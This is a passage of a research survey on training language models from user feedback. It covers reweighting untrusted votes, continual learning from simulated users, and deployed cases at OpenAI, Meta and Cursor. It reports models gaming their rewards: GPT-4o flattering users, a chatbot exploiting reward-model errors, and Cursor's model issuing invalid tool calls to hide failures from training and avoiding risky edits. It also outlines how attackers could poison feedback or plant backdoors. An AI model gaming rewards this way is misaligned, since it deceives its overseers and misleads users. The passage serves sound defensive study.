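A weight learned for one vote can't be applied to new votes, so Driss and colleagues also learned a rule that calculates a weight from the text. An existing model converts the prompt and the two replies into 4,608 numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a learned constant, and converts the total into a positive weight. It has 4,609 parameters however many votes there are, and it performed about as well as separate weights.

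They learned one rule on 45,000 votes and 5,000 STEM examples, then applied it to the full set of 155,577 votes, most of which they hadn't used to learn it. They also used weights from the half-billion-parameter model to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In both tests, models trained with the weights did better than models trained without them at every size. A developer could therefore learn the weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one.

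The new votes came from the same collection as the old ones, so these tests don't show how long a rule stays useful as the assistant and its users change. The rule also ignores who voted, so if a saboteur and an honest user make the same choice between the same replies, their votes get the same weight. That is reasonable for a single vote, but it leaves out evidence from a user's past behaviour.

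### Trust, ignore or reverse

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one number for each annotator and use no trusted labels at all. Their method, TriTrust, trains a reward model on comparisons and assumes that annotator k prefers the first option with probability

σ(α_k × (score of the first − score of the second)).

The trust value α_k is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently prefers the worse option. A negative value reverses the annotator's answers, so even consistently wrong answers provide useful information. The method learns the trust values and the reward model together.

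Fit to the data alone isn't enough to tell the true scores from their exact opposites. Suppose the first option scores two points more than the second and α_k is 1. The formula gives a probability of σ(2), or 88%. If the first option scores two points less and α_k is −1, the product is still 2, so the probability is the same. Reversing every score and every trust value therefore fits any set of comparisons equally well, but a model trained on the reversed scores would learn to do the opposite of what the overseer wants.

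In TriTrust, the majority of annotators determines the sign. All annotators start with equal trust and all options with equal scores, so the first training step follows whichever side has more annotators. Later steps increase the trust placed in annotators who agree with that side. The next table shows how often TriTrust found the correct sign in 200 simulated runs, compared with a version that started from large random scores.

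| Annotators | Equal scores at the start | Random scores at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the method succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and in about half when the two groups were equal in size.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots, with one adversary among four annotators. Robots trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole. Those trained with two of the other methods, including ordinary training with equal weights, almost never succeeded.

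Verified comparisons could settle the sign of the learned scores without a reliable majority. Hosseini and colleagues mention such external anchors as future work. The developer only has to choose between the learned scores and their reverse. If the overseer's judgments match the true order 88% of the time, a majority vote over nine verified comparisons would pick the wrong one only about 0.2% of the time.

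This remedy works only if the adversaries' preferences are the opposite of the overseer's on everything. Real attackers are more likely to lie about one company or one topic. If they were in the majority, the learned scores would be wrong on that topic and right elsewhere, so neither the scores nor their reverse would be correct throughout. TriTrust is also worse at detecting adversaries that lie only some of the time. When an adversary lied at random in a quarter or half of its answers, its trust value was near zero or slightly positive.

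The method also needs far more data per person than a chatbot usually has. Each annotator in the simulations judged 256 pairs, while a typical user in the running case might leave ten ratings. People who disagree with the majority may also just have different values. Hosseini and colleagues warn that a negative trust value could override a legitimate minority view, which would be worse than ignoring it.

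### Random errors are easier

Several methods from 2026 deal with labels that flip by accident. This is a weaker threat, because accidental errors don't support one another.

The first, SelectiveRM, uses no trusted labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which matches users' ratings with the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a way of pairing two collections of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Here, the distance is large if the replies differ in meaning or the rating differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data, roughly the share expected to be correct, and leaves out the ratings that would add the most distance. A thumbs-down on a reply that closely resembles many approved replies is therefore likely to be left out.

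Pan and colleagues flipped 5% to 20% of the labels in three public datasets. With 20% flipped, the method reduced the mean squared error on one of them, HelpSteer, from 0.083 to 0.063. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if adversarial errors look like a genuine pattern. If attackers supplied most of the ratings on one topic, the honest ratings would disagree with their neighbours, and the method could discard them.

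A second method adds a small clean set, 5% of the training data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each reply: μ, the chance that a good reply gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad reply gets a good one. They choose the rates so that the corrected ratings match the clean ones as closely as possible across similar replies. They then replace the loss for a thumbs-up with

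[(1 − ν) × (loss if the reply is good) − μ × (loss if the reply is bad)] / (1 − μ − ν),

and use the mirror image for a thumbs-down. If both rates are 20%, a thumbs-up counts as 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. On average, the errors then cancel.

The next table compares the methods on replies with clean labels. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative score means the model predicts the labels less accurately than always predicting their average would.

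| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gold Loss Correction | yes | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | yes | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

SelectiveRM did better without clean labels than the two older methods did with them, so how a developer uses a trusted set can matter more than having one. Letting the error rate vary between replies was especially important. CleanRM's score on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10 when it used a single rate for every reply. On UltraFeedback, the gains from adding clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set and were negligible when the error rate was 5%.

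CleanRM learns from ratings of single replies, the kind chatbots usually collect. Its error rates can in principle capture a bias that users share. For example, if users often approve flattering but wrong replies, ν is high for those replies. The correction fails when μ and ν add up to 1 or more, because a good rating is then no longer evidence of a good reply. The experiments simulated errors whose probability depended on the reply, but not coordinated attacks.

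### Small targets, blind spots and imitation

A developer who learns 155,577 weights from 3,000 trusted examples can easily fit the peculiarities of those examples. Driss and colleagues saw this happen with the expert set. The first few weight updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while still improving the fit to the 3,000 examples. The same happened in two of the mixtures with bot data. Stopping early helps, but it needs more trusted data, and the 100 examples they used to decide when to stop can measure a model's accuracy only to within about five percentage points. The rule based on text has fewer parameters, 4,609, but that is still more than the overseer's thousand weekly judgments. In the running case, a developer might use 250 judgments to learn the weights and 100 to decide when to stop, and keep some of the rest for an independent test.

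Clean labels are also of little use if they cover the wrong kind of example. Qu and colleagues trained assistants on preference data with 20% to 40% of the labels flipped, and compared two ways of learning the weights. One used clean labels. The other translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and favoured weights that made the model prefer the same reply both times. Averaged over six tests, a judging model preferred the assistant trained with weights to one trained without them 58% of the time when the weights were learned from clean labels, and 61% when they were learned through translation. Qu and colleagues suggest that the small clean set may not have represented the full range of preferences. The translation method suits random errors better than shared ones, since a model that has learned to prefer flattery would probably still prefer it after translation.

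Even for random errors, the weights became less reliable as errors grew more common. In the translation method's test on summaries, when 20% of labels were flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped labels 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On dialogue, the averages at 40% were almost identical, 0.52 and 0.50.

Gaps in the trusted set create a different problem when each vote has its own weight. If a vote about, say, a small company affects no trusted example, the vote's metagradient is close to zero and its weight stays near 1. A false vote on that subject would count as much as it does in ordinary training. Votes that plant a backdoor could also keep their weight, because trusted examples wouldn't contain the attacker's trigger.

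The text-based rule assigns weights by resemblance, so an attacker could exploit it by imitating the kinds of votes that get high weights. If the rule gives high weights to votes on technical questions, the attacker can ask technical questions, vote correctly on most of them, and hide a few false votes among the correct ones. The false votes might then have more influence than they would without weighting. The developer can make this harder by keeping the trusted examples and the rule secret, limiting each account's total weight, and having the overseer check a random sample of the votes with the highest weights.

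## Experiments: models that keep learning from their users

In the experiments on learned weights, the votes existed before training began. But a model that learns from its users every day also produces the work they react to next. Training on a failed attempt as though it had succeeded makes similar failures more likely the next day and gives users fewer good results to approve. If the model is updated every five hours, as at Cursor, an error could affect more than thirty updates in a week.

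In experiments with small models and simulated users, a few accepted failures on the first night often ruined a model. Reading users' reactions more accurately prevented only part of the damage, because users don't always know whether the work succeeded.

### Learning overnight

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The experiments covered 127 simulated "lives", each following one assistant for two weeks to a year. The assistant attempts 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts are good enough to become lessons. Each night, training updates a small set of added parameters so that the assistant imitates those lessons and recent ones from earlier nights.

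Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the assistant has to find and buy a product that fits a request. A daily exam on 50 held-out requests gives a score from 0 to 100. The next table compares the five judges by the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average score on day 14. Without any learning, the model scored 14.2.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
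| True outcome | the benchmark's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | the simulated user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| Self | the model's review of its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| Self, with user | the same review, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| Separate reader | a frozen model's reading of the user's reaction | 39.7, 22.5 and 45.1 for three versions |

The reader's scores come from later experiments, in which the true-outcome judge scored 62 or 63.

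Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first. By day 7, they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, all nine lives had fallen below their day-7 scores. Kongsilp then ran five lives for a year with the self-judge that also had the user's words. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back where they started by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A life with the true-outcome judge stayed between 55 and 64. Three other designs for the added parameters, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't stop the decline.

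Accepted failures are one possible cause, since they made up 17% to 47% of the lessons in the self-judged lives. But among those lives, the share of failures only weakly separated good lives from bad ones. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because every judge except the true outcome gave the model a second try after a rejected attempt, and the model then trained on the difference between the two tries. That extra training may explain part of the gap.

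The skill at stake, completing a purchase, was also simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After training with the true-outcome judge, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A "collapsed" life was one in which the model had stopped buying. The results may not carry over to subtler skills, or to much larger models that judge their own work better.

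### Three ways to read a reaction

The separate reader is a second small model that never changes during a life, so the assistant can't influence how it judges. It receives the request, the user's words and the user's next move, such as leaving or repeating the request, but nothing about the attempt or its result. The assistant learns from an attempt only if the reader classifies the user's reaction as approval.

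Version 1 learned from satisfaction labels on real conversations. Kongsilp tested it with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each outcome. Four of its five lives reached 34 to 59 by day 14 with at most seven lessons each, compared with about 250 for the true-outcome judge. However, Version 1 also treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise.

Version 2 learned from a larger model's labels, which covered more of these difficult cases. It faced a more realistic user who might complain, answer vaguely or give up politely. Three of its five lives collapsed on the first day, each after the reader mistook one to three polite give-ups for successes. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the assistant bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly before leaving, and the reader gave the attempt the highest score.

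Failed attempts also carried extra weight in this experiment because every step was a separate training example. An attempt that ran to the 15-step limit supplied up to 15 examples, while a successful purchase took three or four steps. When Kongsilp weighted all lessons equally and trained only after five new ones had arrived, two of five lives still collapsed.

Version 3 checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if so, rates how good the result was. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8% for version 2. This isn't an independent test, because Kongsilp had seen version 2 fail and included a nearly identical give-up in the new labelling guide. Version 3 was also stricter about real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2.

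Four of version 3's five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome judge's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. They got only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome judge, but version 1's lives got even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Having fewer lessons does make each mistake last longer, because each night's training repeats the latest 40 to 50. A lesson stays in use for about three weeks at two lessons a day, but only about two days at 20.

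### How closely failures track the outcome

Across 97 two-week lives in WebShop, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the lives that used the true-outcome judge, which all had high scores and no failures among their lessons. It is also partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures, so any lesson it then learns is a failed attempt.

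The first night gives a cleaner comparison because all lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate reader in the main experiments, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

### Sincere thanks for failed work

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. Version 3 generally interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

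Interpreting users' reactions more accurately couldn't have fixed this. Suppose two conversations look the same to the customer, but the assistant cancelled the flights in only one of them. The customer gives the same thanks both times, so you can't tell from the reaction which task failed. Even a perfect interpretation of the reaction recovers only what the user believes. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with shoppers who rated a chatbot before using the product.

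A user's approval can even be evidence that the task failed. In conversations recorded before training, the reader found approval after 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. If a quarter of airline tasks succeed, only about one in sixteen approved conversations is a success. This may be partly because the correct answer in some airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request. Approval was much more informative in retail tasks, where it followed 50% of successes and 6% of failures.

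### What a few true outcomes could add

Checking the true outcome of a few attempts could provide the information that users lack. On the first night, each life with a separate reader accepted at most six attempts, so six checks per life would have been enough to remove every failure from that night's lessons. Checks would also expose a bad source of lessons quickly. If 80% of the accepted attempts are failures, five chosen at random have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of all being successes.

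However, removing failures doesn't create good lessons. In the customer-service experiment, the larger model accepted 2.6 lessons a day, but only about 0.5 a day were real successes. Checking the conversations that customers had approved would have been little better than checking at random, because about 20% of them were successes, compared with about 18% of all practice conversations in the lives that used the true outcome.

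Random checks would have found more lessons in WebShop, where version 3 missed nearly 90% of the assistant's good attempts because few reactions were clear enough. An assistant as good as the one trained on true outcomes succeeds in about 20 of 30 attempts, so three random checks a day would add about two lessons, roughly doubling the number of lessons.

Those lessons would also need to cover the full range of tasks. In the customer-service experiment, the true-outcome judge accepted only real successes, but about three quarters of them came from airline tasks. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These results are only suggestive because each condition had just three lives and the exams were small.

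Kongsilp recommends mixing verified outcomes with user reactions but didn't test it. None of the other experiments described here combines a few true-outcome checks with a much larger volume of user reactions either, so they can't show how many checks a continually trained model would need. The theory of verification budgets assumes a much simpler learner than such a model.

The closest test, in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives an assistant one outside score per task. The assistant completes the task once, and a simulated user with a hidden marking scheme returns the score and a comment. The assistant then tries the task seven more times in private copies of the workspace. A frozen copy of the original model uses the simulated user's feedback to write its own marking scheme, then scores the new attempts with it.

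Training depends only on how those seven attempts compare with one another, so the frozen model's error cancels out if it overrates them all by the same amount, but not if it favours one kind of attempt. On held-out research tasks, the method raised a small Gemma 4 model's average score from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for training on the single scored attempt. The method did worse without the outside feedback, so the outside score was useful even for attempts that only the model had scored.

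Tan and colleagues also added a simple automatic check on every attempt, which gave zero reward if the required file was missing or malformed. Without it, the assistant could earn credit by saving plain text under a Word document's file name, and in one test, training eventually collapsed.

*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the user's verdict with tests in a simulated environment. A stronger model repaired the day's failed attempts, and the system trained on the repaired versions that passed the tests. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on unseen tasks rose after each of three nightly cycles and reached 33.4, compared with 18.2 for the best rival method. The stronger model's skill may account for part of the gain, and the experiment lasted only a few days.

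### Learning from the next message

A user's next message can contain a correction as well as a verdict. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use a separate judge model to turn each message into a score and, where possible, a hint about what the assistant should have done. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, remove the separate judge. They show the model the user's next message and measure how it changes the probability of each word in the reply the model has already given. For each word or part of a word, the training signal is

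log [(probability with the next message in view) / (probability without it)].

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant answers "yes" and then explains, and the user objects. If seeing the objection lowers the model's probability of starting an explanation from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the explanation less likely. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns to act without seeing the objection as it would have acted after seeing it.

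The method needs no labels and improved models trained on real conversations. After training on 14,000 conversations selected for useful feedback, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality. With a random sample of conversations, it scored 50.7%, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Older GPT models had written the replies in these conversations, so the experiment doesn't cover the daily loop in which a model's errors affect its own future feedback.

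In a set of examples, unrelated follow-up messages produced almost no signal. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4, the probabilities of the words in the email hardly changed. Occasionally, though, a change of subject counted as mild approval of the previous reply. By contrast, Kongsilp's third reader learns nothing when a user moves on without comment.

This robustness doesn't extend to relevant but harmful messages. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method increases the reward of whichever user is replying, so a user who prefers flattery would teach the model to flatter. In simulations, the model adopted a user's preferred style within about 50 exchanges and quickly switched when the user's preference reversed. A hostile user could exploit this speed. The researchers warn that repeated interaction could steer a model towards unsafe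 behaviour, and that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals".

### Limiting how far a lesson spreads

A correct lesson can still do harm if the model applies it too widely. If one user asks for a cooking analogy, the model shouldn't put cooking analogies in every explanation. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate requests and sort them by asking whether every fully correct answer to the original task would have to satisfy them:

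- A correction of a factual error is a fix, because every correct answer needs it.
- A request for a cooking analogy is an optional refinement, because an answer can be correct without one.
- A request for an unrelated poem provides no lesson about the original answer.

Two sets of added parameters are then trained separately. One is trained on the fixes and drafts every reply. The other takes the task and the draft as input, and either leaves the draft unchanged or recommends a refinement.

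With the same Qwen3 model, this raised the average score on MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, from 49.2 to 55.9. Self-distillation from whole messages reached 49.6. With a 14-billion-parameter model, sending fixes and refinements through the same parameters lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1. The second set of parameters also needed training examples of drafts that should be left unchanged. Without them, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

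The gains persisted through a second round, in which the updated model collected new feedback on its own replies. But the simulated users gave unusually helpful feedback. An AI annotator found that 97% of the simulated tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with about 50% of tasks from real conversations. When Li and colleagues trained on the real conversations, the model improved only slightly on similar requests.

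Their sorting rule limits the spread of a sincere preference, but it relies on the original model to recognise false corrections. If a user confidently makes a false correction about something the model doesn't know, the system could treat it as a fix and teach it to everyone.

### Noisy feedback without attackers

None of these five experiments includes users who deliberately try to damage the model.

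| Study | Users | Unreliable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Kongsilp | simulated | polite, vague, silent or uninformed reactions |
| Tan and colleagues | simulated | missing feedback, and misleading feedback at set rates |
| Liu and colleagues | one simulated user | none from the user, though the assistant's attempts are often faulty |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | real and simulated | unclear or irrelevant messages, and changing preferences |
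| Li and colleagues | real and simulated | ambiguous, conflicting or irrelevant requests |

Some of the real conversations may come from hostile users, but neither study that used these conversations measured the effect of such users. Tan and colleagues come closest to testing an attack. Their model still did better than the untrained one when feedback had an 80% chance of being misleading, but the test lasted only 20 training steps and included no attacker who adapted to the method.

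Kongsilp's third reader would offer little protection against deliberate lies. It rejects polite thanks that don't approve the result, but an attacker can say that a failed result was perfect. On a personal device, this would mostly harm the attacker's own assistant. If many people share an assistant, honest feedback might dilute the false praise, but these experiments don't measure how much false praise the model could withstand over repeated updates.

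## Observations of deployed systems

Simulated users react to a model only in ways the researcher anticipated. A few companies that train on feedback from real customers have published accounts of their experience. The most detailed account of a failure concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, when the product had about 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one update. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. After its release on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered users, validated their doubts,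 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen even if nobody deliberately turns the primary reward down. Suppose the primary reward scores a plain reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the user reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If the user reward's weight w is 0.25, the plain reply still wins, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 is more than 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. If another change, such as better memory of what a user likes, then raises the flattering reply's lead on the user reward to 0.7, the flattering reply wins by 0.175 to 0.15, even though each change would have looked harmless when tested separately.

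These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reported the same pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI relied on users' approval again when it decided whether to release the update. The model did well in offline tests, and users liked it in a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no formal evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

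The A/B test couldn't correct the error in training because it measured much the same thing as the training feedback. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and product usage. If users like flattery, a flattering model can score better on all three.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and before the launch had opened a channel to discuss the problem.

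Users' public complaints about the assistant's general manner then helped expose the flattery that their ratings had rewarded. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce it, and on Monday the company began a full return to the previous version. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A release check that compares each update only with the previous version would therefore have used an already sycophantic model as its baseline.

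OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Under this policy, trusted oversight can block a launch whatever its weight in training. The company also promised sycophancy tests, more attention to expert testers, and an early trial for users who want to give detailed feedback.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Later ratings can help when users discover only afterwards that advice was bad. They help less when users keep liking flattery, and the rate at which users returned was also higher for the April version.

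*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a related approach on a video platform, where a recommender learns from a small number of questionnaire answers as well as abundant viewing behaviour. Reported satisfaction and watch time both rose in live tests. Because the questionnaire answers also came from users, they could correct for thoughtless viewing but not for preferences that users would also state when asked.

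The GPT-4o case shows that this kind of failure can pass a professional review and reach hundreds of millions of people, but not which weight would have prevented it. OpenAI published neither its weights nor an estimate of the users' bias, which a developer needs to calculate the best weight. It called its explanation an early assessment and described no test in which it removed one change and kept the others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company reached a firmer conclusion internally, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they give no figures either.

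### A live test with published weights

Meta did publish the weights it gave to user feedback in training. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of three models, which differed only in how heavily their training weighted predicted heart reactions. Each model answered at least a million prompts. In the next table, the helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments, and the other results come from the live test.

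| Weight on hearts | Share of total (w) | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models therefore learned to end conversations. The model trained with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a user who had typed gibberish. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

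Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a healthy balance because they saw no repeated goodbyes at that level. But the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, so the change began well before it became an obvious failure. The 9.7% gain at that weight is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a million prompts yield only about a thousand hearts.

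A weight of 0.09 may not be safe elsewhere, because its effect depends on the scale of each reward and how long training continues. But this test shows the direction of the trade-off more clearly than the GPT-4o case, because the three models were otherwise trained the same way.

Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. None of those models had trained on the score, so none had learned to exploit it. Han and colleagues suggest using the predictor to block releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential, because a gate based on hearts alone would have favored the model that kept saying goodbye.

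### Annotators first, users second

Another Meta team gave user ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the models behind the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward.

The team gave four reasons for not training directly on predicted thumbs-ups:

- Users often skip a useful clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
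- Ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.
- The share of positive ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the topic instead of the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the rating of the latest reply.

Putting annotators first didn't prevent every failure. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 higher than the old version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored it higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model. The team now treats a large gap between the two models' win rates as a warning and aims to keep win rates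 below 65%.

The next three versions raised engagement again, but a limit based on one clear failure is only a rule of thumb. Engagement is also a measure of user behaviour, and the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The rise in engagement therefore doesn't show that the team's method would have stopped the GPT-4o update, which users were also keen to return to.

The same project offers rare evidence of how quickly trusted judgments become outdated. A reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply in 72.5% of comparisons from that batch, but in only 57.2% from a batch dated 18 October. In live conversations between annotators and the chatbot, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. The annotators' guidelines had hardly changed, so a change in the conversations is a likely cause. Adding the October data restored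 most of the accuracy. A thousand trusted judgments collected a month ago may therefore be a poor guide to a developer's current model.

The team also compared ways of using annotators' time. Training a reward model seemed to make almost no difference when the test used one annotator's choice for each pair of replies, with accuracy rising from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On test pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, whether the training labels had unanimous support or came from one annotator each. Having several annotators label each pair was therefore much more useful for the test set than for the training set, though the team warns that this may not hold for factual tasks.

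### A coding model trained on its users

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to it. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, converts their responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Because the cycle is short, most of the data comes from the model being trained, but the rewards are so noisy that each update still needs a large batch.

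In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also don't say how closely these measures match the training rewards, so the tests may miss some of the same problems that the rewards miss.

One of the test suites, CursorBench, depends less on customers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. It measures whether the code works, as well as its quality and efficiency, and the company adds harder tasks as customers' habits change. CursorBench is a trusted signal used as a gate, and OpenAI had no comparable test for flattery. But a fixed set of tasks can detect only the faults it covers, and Jackson and colleagues describe two faults that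 arose from the rewards.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the second, the model learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. The share of edits that stay in the code might not have revealed this problem, since a model that attempts only safe edits could score well on it.

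### Whether users expose these tricks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because tricks that pass a benchmark are less likely to satisfy people with real work to do. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. Their examples give the argument limited support. In the first, users' displeasure never reached the training data, and in the second, the company's own monitoring revealed the problem.

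Coding suits the argument better than most uses of a chatbot. A programmer can run the code, and Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour. But a programmer may not notice a missing security check, and the faulty edit would then stay in the code and count as a success. In a chat about personal problems, the user may have no such way to test a response. The users who preferred GPT-4o's flattery and those who reacted to goodbyes with hearts were pleased by behaviour that the developers considered worse. So were the simulated airline customers who thanked an assistant for work it hadn't done.

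A thousand checks can also miss harm that affects only a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A random sample of a thousand users would have about an even chance of including none of them. The analysis doesn't show that the chatbot caused these symptoms, but it does show how many vulnerable people can go unnoticed in an overall approval rate.

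### Feedback in real chat logs

Most users never press a rating button, but many comment on a reply in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers hand-labelled 108 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, from a free chat service. They counted praise, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. Nearly every message from the fifth onwards contained feedback, and most of the feedback was negative.

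Finding this feedback automatically is much harder. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A developer who collects feedback this way gets the classifier's errors as well as the users' errors.

In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users tried to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Training the model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce those violations.

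The researchers then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. The next table gives the results for WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new answers in the last two rows.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
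| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
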